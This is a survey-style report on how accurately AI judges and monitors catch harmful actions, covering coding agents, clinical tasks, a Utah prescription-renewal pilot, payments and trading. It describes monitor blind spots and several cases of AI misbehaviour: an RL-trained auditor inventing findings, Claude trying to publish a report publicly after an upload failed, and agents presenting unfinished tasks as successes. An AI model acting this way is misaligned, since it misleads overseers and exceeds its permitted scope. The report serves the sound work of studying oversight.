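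The investigation also shows a risk of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's conclusions. METR's staff warned that their analysis agents had probably influenced their own impressions. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. A person who reads only the auditor's summary may then accept the first agent's account of its own behavior without seeing the evidence. These are the investigators' own observations, and nobody measured how often the agents' influence led them to a wrong conclusion. A proper test would compare the decisions of reviewers shown a mixture of correct and incorrect verdicts with those of reviewers shown none.

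Raising the alarm threshold gives reviewers less to read but lets more misbehavior through. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) finds this trade-off in most of the model-based monitors it tested. Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors aren't practical where an organization must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. That estimate still needs to be corrected, for example with a random audit. If 2% of records contain misbehavior, the auditor in the table flags 6.9% of all records, more than three times the true share.

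Developers can also train auditors to raise fewer false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. It learned to invent concerning findings when rewarded for them, and to state conclusions it hadn't established when rewarded for detecting a planted behavior. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by including models with nothing to find. When half of the training used such models, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99% while the quality of its investigations improved. The incentive to invent findings could also affect human teams that measure an auditor by how many problems it reports.

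### Where a person's attention does the most good

An operator can have the judge ask a person only about uncertain cases. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the share *h* of harmful actions that the person would stop. Suppose a harmful action costs $50,000, a needless block costs $50, a question costs $5 of the person's time, and the person always approves harmless actions. At a probability of harm of about 0.1%, approving and blocking both cost about $50 on average. Asking costs

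$$5 + 50(1-h)$$

This is less than $50 only if *h* is above 10%. For the testers, *h* was 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts, so each extra question may make later ones less worth asking.

People are likely to do better when the question is about something only they know, such as what they meant to permit. For example, the judge could ask whether the user wants to overwrite the shared branch instead of guessing. None of these studies tested such questions on users. The closest result is for choosing between agents, where leaving some close pairs undecided roughly halved a judge's error rate on the rest.

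Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. The review is also a good time for the user to state the kind of rules that kept agents within scope in the tests by Yang and colleagues. No study here measured whether people notice a dangerous step in a plan.

A plan also can't cover what the agent improvises. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. A reviewer who approved the original upload would have had no reason to expect the attempt to publish the report publicly.

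Having people review only irreversible actions would sharply reduce the number of prompts. In the earlier example, a person would review only about 80 of the 10,000 actions. If those included all ten harmful ones, one prompt in eight would be harmful, and reviewers would no longer be looking for something so rare. Neither company has tested whether people catch more harmful actions under this arrangement. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given how many dangerous commands its testers approved, that advice is safest if the person can add blocks but can't override the judge's.

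People can also improve the judge before users rely on it. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories and showed Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the judge more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised judge caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the false-approval rate fell from 12% to 7%. The revision therefore removed about two fifths of the judge's misses, whereas the testers caught about one in twenty. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of commands differ and Apollo designed its attacks to be harder than ordinary use. But a correction to the judge applies to every later session and doesn't depend on anyone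 staying alert.

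## Evidence from medicine

In medicine, either kind of error by a judge can injure a patient. A false approval can let through a tenfold overdose or an answer that misses an emergency, and a false rejection can delay treatment. By contrast, when a judge needlessly blocks a coding agent, the agent usually has to retry or someone loses a few minutes.

Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 requests to renew a prescription, of which 0.5% are unsafe. It wrongly approves 10% of the unsafe requests and wrongly rejects 3% of the safe ones (all three figures are invented). It therefore approves 5 of the 50 unsafe renewals and stops about 300 of the 9,950 safe ones, which then have to wait for a doctor. Compared with approving everything, the judge prevents 45 unsafe renewals but causes about 300 delays. That is worthwhile only if an unsafe renewal does at least six or seven times as much harm as a delay.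 A short wait for a vitamin does almost no harm, but a patient who runs out of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, could have a stroke. The right threshold for stopping a renewal therefore differs from drug to drug.

### Judges and physicians on the same answers

The most widely used check of a medical judge comes from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. A model, originally GPT-4.1, grades answers to health questions against written criteria. OpenAI also published a set of physicians' verdicts for testing graders. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), the set contains 29,511 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion, each labeled by two to five physicians.

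The test compares the grader's verdicts with each physician's labels, then compares each physician's labels with those of the other physicians. The score, macro F1, averages how well the verdicts identify the criteria an answer met and those it didn't, so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. A perfect match scores 1. In *MeditronFO*, a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

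A grader can match or beat individual raters because the raters disagree with each other, so that result doesn't mean the grader knows more medicine. The result can also change with the sample. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested graders on 52 of the original English conversations. They scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The *MeditronFO* test covered 3,671 conversations, so it is better evidence of average performance. Neither test shows how many dangerous answers a grader passes, because the score doesn't separate dangerous mistakes from minor ones.

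Physicians often disagree on this kind of task. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians judged answers from recent models and agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

The choice of grader also changes a model's score. One OpenAI model scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark when Gemma graded it instead of GPT-4.1. With Gemma, it also scored 11.6 points higher on the benchmark's hardest questions, but 6.4 points lower on a third set. No single adjustment can make the two graders' scores comparable.

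### Judges that are too lenient or too strict

Studies that focus on safety find large errors in both directions. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models respond. A safe response would acknowledge the missing information or ask for it. Four judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, assessed the responses, and three physicians assessed a sample of 50.

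The judges considered between 66% and 84% of the sample appropriate. One independent clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%, so whether the judges look lenient depends partly on which clinician supplies the reference labels. The published rates also set a minimum for missed problems. On average, a judge flagged about 12 of the 50 responses as overconfident. Even if every flag was correct, this is how many it must have missed:

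| Reference labels | Overconfident responses | Fewest an average judge could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of the three physicians | 23 | 11 (48%) |
| More lenient clinician | 15 | 3 (20%) |

Afrasyab was one of the three physicians, so the majority labels aren't fully independent. The deletions were also crude, and 14 of the 33 different prompts in the sample could still be answered after the cut. On the 28 responses where a clinical question had lost important information, the gap between the judges and the majority grew from 21 points to 29. The judges also tended to favor models from their own company, enough to change which model looked least overconfident.

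In another study, the judge was far too strict. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that a judge flagged 44% of 120 responses as unsafe, while a majority of the physicians considered only eight (6.7%) unsafe. The judge caught all eight but also flagged about 45 of the 112 safe responses, a false-rejection rate of 40%, so only 15% of its flags were correct. Eight cases are too few to show that the judge rarely misses unsafe responses, since the 95% interval for its false-approval rate runs from zero to 37%.

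The physicians' labels needed checking too. On a second set of 90 responses, one of the three physicians labeled 87.8% unsafe, up from 5.8% on the first set, and gave nearly identical explanations for 79 of the 90. The researchers excluded those labels. The other two physicians agreed with each other 97.1% of the time. They also rejected the judge's "unsafe" verdict in all 46 cases they could assess in which a second model had rated the response safe.

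*PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that talk to patients and uses a jury of models to score them. The jury's safety score was within one level of the clinicians' score 79% of the time, and the jury was almost a full level stricter on average. Clinicians were within one level of each other 63% to 93% of the time, depending on what they were scoring. The jury could still miss harm, because a one-level difference may separate a safe response from an unsafe one, and a judge that is strict on average can still be lenient in the worst cases.

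A judge may also be reliable for one medical task and unreliable for another. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons of judges with people. In one, a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues, a judge agreed closely with people on clinical summaries. In another, the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. The results above support *AI Consilium*'s recommendation to check a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

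### Planted errors in an agent's medical work

Unlike the studies of written answers, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tests whether a judge notices harmful actions, using agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated health-record system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct trajectories, each with one planted error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. Six openly available models judged the originals and the copies separately.

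The reference label is the planted error, so physicians' disagreements don't affect it. Ghafouri's main measure is the share of faulty copies that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags, which is the Youden index. These are the averages for the six judges:

| What the judge could read | Index when the error left the final answer unchanged | Index when it changed the final answer | Correct trajectories flagged |
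|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that reads only the final answer can't detect a skipped blood test if the answer is the same either way. Showing judges the record system's replies helped most with misreported values, because they could then compare the agent's figure with the real one. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the judges overall and made them worse at catching misreported values. Anthropic's permission checker reads neither the replies nor the reasoning. These results suggest that leaving out the reasoning is sensible, but leaving out the replies could be harmful in a hospital.

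When the judges could see everything, they caught 93% of wrong doses but only 49% of misreported values. Five of the six judges caught all nine tenfold overdoses. MedGemma, the only model tuned for medicine, missed four. In some cases, a judge detected an error but still passed the trajectory. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine of them described a contradiction between the agent's figure and the record.

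Fixed rules caught some errors that the judges missed. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The study can't show how many false alarms the checker would add, because Ghafouri chose only originals that had already passed it. Combining all six judges raised the index only slightly, from 0.81 for the best judge to about 0.85.

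These errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghafouri scripted 32 of the 34 correct medication orders instead of taking them from agents, and no clinician reviewed the severity ratings. Even so, Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of trajectories contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right.

### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, an AI system made by the company Doctronic has been handling prescription renewals for patients in Utah. The state agreed not to enforce some of its medical licensing rules against the company for 12 months. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. A renewal works as follows:

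1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a database of dispensed drugs.
3. A chatbot asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health.
4. The system applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or passes the request to a doctor.

It covers about 190 common drugs and no controlled substances. It can't start a new prescription or change a dose.

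The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases:

| Phase | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterward |
| All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In the first phase, a doctor decides whether a renewal is allowed. From the second phase on, the system can send renewals to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval, although pharmacists and patients can still ask for a doctor. Under the agreement, an LLM judge also reviews every conversation with a patient. The agreement doesn't give error rates for this judge or specify whether its verdict can stop a renewal.

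The rule for ending the first review is vague. Under the agreement, the company will measure how often doctors agree with the system, but the agreement sets no minimum. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) adds that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase begins, but doesn't define the term. It responds to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members wanted the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

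In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated prescription refills soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Its Utah pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began, Fierce Healthcare reports in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *Drug Topics* (April 2026) lists a second Utah agreement, with Legion Health.

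### What the agreement figures measure

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months of the pilot. The system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

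Fierce Healthcare also reports that a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two doctors supported 97% of the recommendations. The second review could only raise the figure from 91%, because it did not include the renewals that the first doctor had accepted.

Neither percentage is a false-approval rate, but they are enough to calculate one. Suppose a case is unacceptable for automatic renewal if the doctor wanted more information or agreed with the referral:

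| | First doctor's verdict | Either doctor's support is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with recommended renewals | 91% | 97% |
| Disputed renewals per 100 requests | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| False-approval rate | 25% | 10% |
| False-rejection rate | 12% | 11% |

These rates don't measure harm, because a doctor can want a lab result without finding the renewal dangerous. But they show that a system can reach 91% agreement and still recommend renewal in a quarter of the cases that a doctor would have held back.

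The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun. The company's proposal also cites a 99.2% match between its system's treatment plans and those of clinicians, but that figure comes from 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals.

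The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe without a doctor. One reason is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so if a fact is missing, both can make the same mistake. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists facts that a full health record may contain and a dispensing record may not, such as declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office recommends encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it, because pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information. It also concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

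The memo proposes stricter rules for some drugs. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the approved list. Before renewing apixaban and similar drugs, the system would have to ask about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting medicines, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. The memo would also require a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, which seems to conflict with its statement that the list already excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring.

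On its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Office reported after about three months that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed the cases where its system and the doctors disagreed and rated them as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but Doctronic did the rating itself. Doctors could also stop any bad renewal during that period, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform without them.

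### How much 250 patients can show

The first phase is too small to detect rare dangers. At the invented error rates from the start of this section, the system approves an unsafe renewal in 1 of every 2,000 requests. If each patient makes one request, the chance of at least one such case is 12% among the first 250 patients and 46% among all 1,250 in the first two phases. Even if doctors reviewed both groups perfectly, they would be more likely than not to find no unsafe approvals. If they found none among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% of renewals.

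In the third phase, doctors who reviewed a random 10% of renewals would see on average one unsafe approval in every 20,000. Their reviews can eventually give an unbiased estimate of the error rate if they have the facts they need, but the estimate would come too late for most of the patients affected.

The company may also change the system between phases. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which doctors considered it overcautious. If the company does this by lowering the standard for approval, false approvals will probably increase, and the earlier figures will no longer apply.

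### Sepsis alarms

Hundreds of US hospitals use an automated warning model from Epic, a health-records company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model worked poorly outside Epic's own data. It scores patients rather than AI agents, but the measurement problems are similar.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments. The alert caught too few cases to be useful, and random alerts would have been about as good at identifying patients without sepsis. The alert was live during the test, so it may have prompted doctors to order tests and antibiotics, which could have changed the model's later scores. Permission checkers have the same problem, because once people act on a warning, it is harder to tell what would have happened without it.

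The second version of the sepsis model ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But its performance varied widely between institutions, and it produced many alerts, most of them false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

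The results also depend on what the researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* analyzed the second version's results in two ways:

| | Each hospital stay counted once | Each prediction counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis case above a non-case | 86% | 62% |
| Alerts that were right | 14.5% | about 4% |

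The second column is closer to what staff experience, with about 24 false alerts for every real one. If a monitor reads an agent's work at every step, its results could differ just as much depending on whether its developer counts sessions or steps.

Too many alerts can lead a hospital to turn off its alert system. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, and adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Many of the warnings may have been justified, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

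### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared breast cancer screening with and without AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them find cancers. It didn't judge an agent, so the trial is useful here only for its design, which shows how to measure both kinds of error and what happens to patients afterward.

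Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to the two groups, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval, which is that users chose their own group.

Finding false alarms was relatively quick, because further tests show whether a woman has cancer. Finding missed cancers took much longer. The researchers had to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, usually one and a half to two years later. HealthDay (2026) reports those rates, and epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the other two measures:

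| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interval rates work out to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures in the first row work out to about 76 more cancers found by screening with AI. Since the two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers at the start, most of those 76 probably wouldn't have been diagnosed before the next screening without AI. Without the follow-up, the higher detection rate would have suggested a much larger reduction in missed cancers.

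A similar trial of automated renewals would randomly assign requests to the AI system or to ordinary care, then follow all the patients, whether their requests were approved or refused. The trial would have to be large. If ordinary care approved 5 unsafe renewals per 10,000 requests and the AI system approved 10, researchers would need about 47,000 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

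## Evidence from orders, payments and finance

The studies below count AI judges' wrong approvals and wrong rejections, mostly in simulations. None of them measures how much money a customer or company lost as a result, although losses on orders, payments and trades are in dollars and so should be easier to measure than harm to patients.

### A judge whose notes had no effect

The agent in *Catching One in Five* takes food orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. It searches the menu, changes the customer's cart, answers questions, and places an order only after the customer confirms it. Zhang and colleagues tested this live product using a program that played the customer and sent five to nine messages per conversation, so no real order depended on the result.

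Reviewers read the conversations and the agent's tool calls in full, and their findings served as the reference labels. In one batch they found nine recurring faults, and the automatic checks had caught two of them (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the release gate had not failed any of the conversations.

These two results probably describe different parts of the system. Judging by the conversation numbers, the first batch appears to be part of the second. If so, the gate can't have caught the two faults, because it passed all 100 conversations. They more likely came from a separate log that records any conversation with a failing score.

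The judge gave each conversation a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It wrote such a note for 125 of 220 conversations. According to a keyword search, 114 of the notes described a problem with the state of the order, such as an item the customer never asked for or a confirmation the agent ignored. The judge had no category for these problems, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice.

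None of the 125 notes led to a failure, because the gate never read the judge's scores or notes. No note led to a failure in an earlier set of 381 conversations either. The gate failed 121 of them, every time because the agent had returned no response, and passed all 144 in which the agent replied and the judge wrote a note.

In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, then writes "actually I just realised I'm allergic to dairy" and tells the agent to confirm anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before placing the order. The judge classified this kind of conversation under brand voice, and the gate passed it. With a real customer, the same error could lead to an allergic reaction, and the company's records would show a problem with tone.

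Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected a defect but the system discarded the observation. They also argue that a judge that scores only the latest reply can't detect faults that develop over several messages. In another test, the customer asks for the total, then asks two questions about caffeine, and finally says "just confirm my order". The judge has to identify which order the customer means to assess the agent's reply. The notes show that the judge detected some faults of this kind, but the study doesn't match them one by one with the reviewers' findings, so the number of faults it failed to detect is unknown.

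Connecting the notes to the gate could also block good conversations. Two people independently checked 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a combined total of 16 conversations (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations. If the 80 were typical, at most about 35% of the conversations with notes could have a real defect, so most of the conversations blocked by a gate that acted on every note would be good. The true share may be higher, since each person missed defects that the other found. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and showing the judge how the cart changed between messages, but haven't tested either idea.

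### Why a report of zero failures can't be corrected

The Rogan–Gladen formula can usually correct a reported defect rate. It starts by subtracting the gate's false-rejection rate, so if the reported rate is zero, the corrected estimate can't be above zero for any gate that is better than chance. But people had confirmed 23 defects in those 100 conversations. A gate reports zero defects both when the agent makes none and when the gate can't detect them, and only human review of the conversations can distinguish the two cases.

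When the gate reports some defects, the defect rate can be corrected, but the result may be very rough. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. They assumed the false-rejection rate instead of measuring it. They also used the share of recurring faults that the checks captured, although the formula needs the share of defective conversations captured.

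The study covers one company, one brand and one judge. Its counts are small, and it mixes recurring faults, individual defects and whole conversations, so the 22% and the zero don't measure the same thing. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, and the test program favored difficult conversations. The evidence that the judge wasn't connected to the gate is much firmer, because Zhang and colleagues established this from the software and its logs. Another company can check for the same fault by giving its gate a conversation with a known defect.

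### Orders that only look complete

A better connection helps only if the verdicts contain useful information. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges can recognize false success, where an agent acts as if it has finished a task that it hasn't. On simulated customer-service tasks, it measured how often a judge ranked a true success above a false one. Guessing would give 50%. None of the five judges exceeded 65% with any of the five kinds of prompt, even with the full task specification. The judges were also harsher on failures the agent admitted than on failures it presented as successes.

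Polite closing messages don't explain all of this. In a second benchmark, agents mark a task as complete in a database instead of writing a closing message. GPT-4o scored 54% there, with a checklist explaining that an agent that only reads data can't change anything. Ordinary code could do that particular check by looking for a call that changes something.

### Judging an agent's payments

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests fraud detectors on synthetic payment sessions based on prices and failure rates from a real payment service. Srivastava and Paul planted 20 kinds of fraud in the sessions, which gave them the reference labels. They work at Gordon AI, which released the detectors.

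An LLM judge read the agent's stated reasons for its payments. Across the four kinds of fraud that such reasons might reveal, it caught 26% of cases on average and flagged 13.3% of legitimate ones. Its false-approval rate was therefore about 74%, and its Youden index about 0.13. A list of fixed text patterns caught 20% and flagged no legitimate cases. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

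The judge read the agent's explanation but not the payment, so it caught only 5% of cases where the two contradicted each other. It caught 53% of cases where the agent was planning to evade a rule, for example by splitting a payment to stay under a limit. These figures are imprecise because the reasoning data contained only 51 distinct texts.

Some fraud leaves no trace in the agent's reasoning. For example, a genuine seller can deliver a real service but charge 15% to 70% more than the quoted price. In the simulated data, about 15% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quote. Srivastava and Paul's complete set of detectors, which are ordinary programs, caught 3% of this overcharging and flagged 6.5% of legitimate sessions. Detection was no better than chance for eight of the 20 kinds of fraud.

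The programs did much better on accidental double payments. About 20% of simulated payments failed, agents retried 70% of those, and 65% of the retries paid twice, so roughly 9% of payments led to a duplicate without any fraud. A simple check flagged 410 of the 411 sessions with a duplicate. An operator should probably add that check before considering a judge.

A judge that examines one payment at a time may also miss fraud that depends on earlier events. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested banking agents against callers who adapt their approach during a conversation. In some tasks, a request looks valid by itself but is unsafe because the caller has already failed an identity check. The four agents scored between 49% and 65% on security in a single trial. They were tested without a separate judge, so these scores show how much fraud a judge would have to catch but don't measure how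 much it would miss.

Adding a safety model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated credit, insurance, payment and other financial work, and used changes in the database to determine whether an attack had succeeded. The safety models tested showed a severe trade-off between catching attacks and letting legitimate business through.

### Judging trades

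Models did better when they checked orders against explicit trading rules. In *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), four models reviewed 256 orders that a trading agent had submitted in a simulated market. The reference labels came from a program that enforces the market's rules, which had accepted half of the orders and rejected the rest.

Each model reviewed the orders under several conditions. In the first, it saw the account, the rules and the order. The second added the trading agent's explanation, and the third also told the judge to check the order explicitly. These are the false-approval rates:

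| Judge | Order and rules | With the agent's explanation | With an instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

No judge rejected more than two of the 128 acceptable orders under these conditions. Claude Fable's false approvals more than doubled when it read the agent's explanation, then fell to two when it had to check explicitly. The changes for the other three models could be due to chance. The result for Claude Fable supports Anthropic's choice to hide the agent's explanations from its permission checker, although telling the judge to check worked even better here.

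In a further test, Luo and colleagues also showed the judges the program's decision. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still approved 14% of the orders that the program had rejected.

Every order the judges wrongly approved required more cash or shares than the trader had, or broke a limit on the total size of the trader's positions. The judges never approved an order that broke the daily price limit or the ban on same-day resale. Checking cash, shares and position limits takes only simple arithmetic, and the program that supplied the labels would have stopped all the wrongly approved orders. A firm with such a program doesn't need a judge for these rules, though it might need one for rules that are hard to write as code, which this test didn't cover.

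Luo and colleagues also tested the models as market monitors. Each model had to decide whether a marked trading record was part of a pattern of manipulation, such as placing large orders and then canceling them. The 900 records were synthetic, and half were part of such a pattern. The models relied partly on account names that hinted at the answer. When the researchers replaced these with neutral names, a score that combines precision with the share of cases caught fell by 8 to 18 points.

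The next table compares the three tests. The monitors' false-rejection rates are approximate because they come from precision and detection figures that Luo and colleagues averaged over 45 groups of records.

| What the model judged | Source of the reference labels | False-approval rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's reasons for its payments (Srivastava and Paul) | Planted fraud | 74% | 13% |
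| A trading agent's orders, with its explanation (Luo and colleagues) | A program that enforces the rules | 15–18% | 0–2% |
| Possible market manipulation (Luo and colleagues) | Planted patterns | 8–29% | 25–62% |

Trading firms have reason to study actual losses. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, warns that an agent can act on a false claim and lose money before anyone verifies it. For example, one agent could buy because of an invented earnings report, and others could react to its trades. The survey found only one primary study that focuses on this risk.

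### False alarms when fraud is rare

Banks used fixed rules and statistical models to screen transactions long before LLM judges existed. Luo and colleagues included both kinds of detector in their market test, one with handwritten rules and the other a logistic regression model trained on 900 labeled records. The regression model outperformed all four language models, although the language models had no labeled examples to learn from.

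Half of the test records were manipulation, whereas real cases are rare. Suppose that only 10 of 10,000 records are manipulation (an invented base rate) and that the error rates stay the same:

| Detector | Real cases caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model (older kind) | 9.0 | about 960 | 0.9% |
| Handwritten rules (older kind) | 7.2 | about 1,800 | 0.4% |
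| Claude Fable | 7.5 | about 2,500 | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.2 | about 6,200 | 0.1% |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, even the best detector requires about 160 hours of review to find nine cases. A bank that acts on alarms without review saves those hours, but its customers face about 960 needless refusals or delays. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because many of the innocent records in the test were next to suspicious ones and were unusually hard to judge. The calculation concerns simulated market abuse and doesn't estimate false alarms at any real bank.

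A model's overall accuracy is a poor indicator of this problem. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) tested whether agents can recognize news that might move a stock. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by only one correct answer on the important events, but GPT-5.4 raised alarms on 5.7% of the irrelevant items and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24.9%. An analyst using Claude Opus 4.8 would therefore have about four times as many of these alarms to read. The rates are approximate, because the study counted escalated items instead of having experts label each alarm.

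Whether false alarms or missed fraud cost more depends on payment size. In Srivastava and Paul's data from the real service, the median payment was $0.007. They assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much, so reviewing a typical payment would lose money even if the payment were certain to be fraudulent. Their detectors cost $138 to run on test payments worth $18, and $123 of that cost was for review.

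Srivastava and Paul then kept the error rates fixed and varied only the median payment. The total cost, including missed fraud, fell from about seven times the value of the payments at $0.007 to 30% at $0.50 and 21% at $500. For the smallest payments, nearly all the cost comes from reviewing alarms, so a small increase in false rejections is expensive. Above about $0.50, most of the cost comes from missed fraud, so false approvals matter more. For tiny payments, they suggest that a person should review an agent once enough evidence has accumulated against it, instead of reviewing single payments.

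### Who bears the loss

The consequences of wrongly approving a payment depend first on whether anyone can reverse it. Srivastava and Paul studied a system in which the agent pays before it receives the service, the payment is final, and there is no process for disputes. If a judge wrongly approves such a payment, the agent's owner loses the money unless the seller chooses to return it or someone else has agreed to cover the loss.

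Where payments are reversible, the owner may be able to recover the money, and the risk can shift to the other party. A dishonest customer could buy something through an agent and then claim that the agent acted without permission. Srivastava and Paul expect this to become the main form of fraud wherever customers can reverse a charge. They say such a claim is currently impossible to disprove because nothing records what the customer allowed the agent to do. A written authorization scope could therefore help settle disputes as well as help the judge decide correctly. Who pays will still depend on contracts and the country's payment law.

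A company that uses agents on behalf of clients may be liable for the clients' losses. *Agentic Trading* suggests that the company may need records of the agent's sources, its automatic checks and any human review to satisfy regulators. The company's insurance may not cover the losses. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found significant gaps in standard policies. According to the same report, US lawsuits related to generative AI increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025.

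### What bank supervisors ask of a judge

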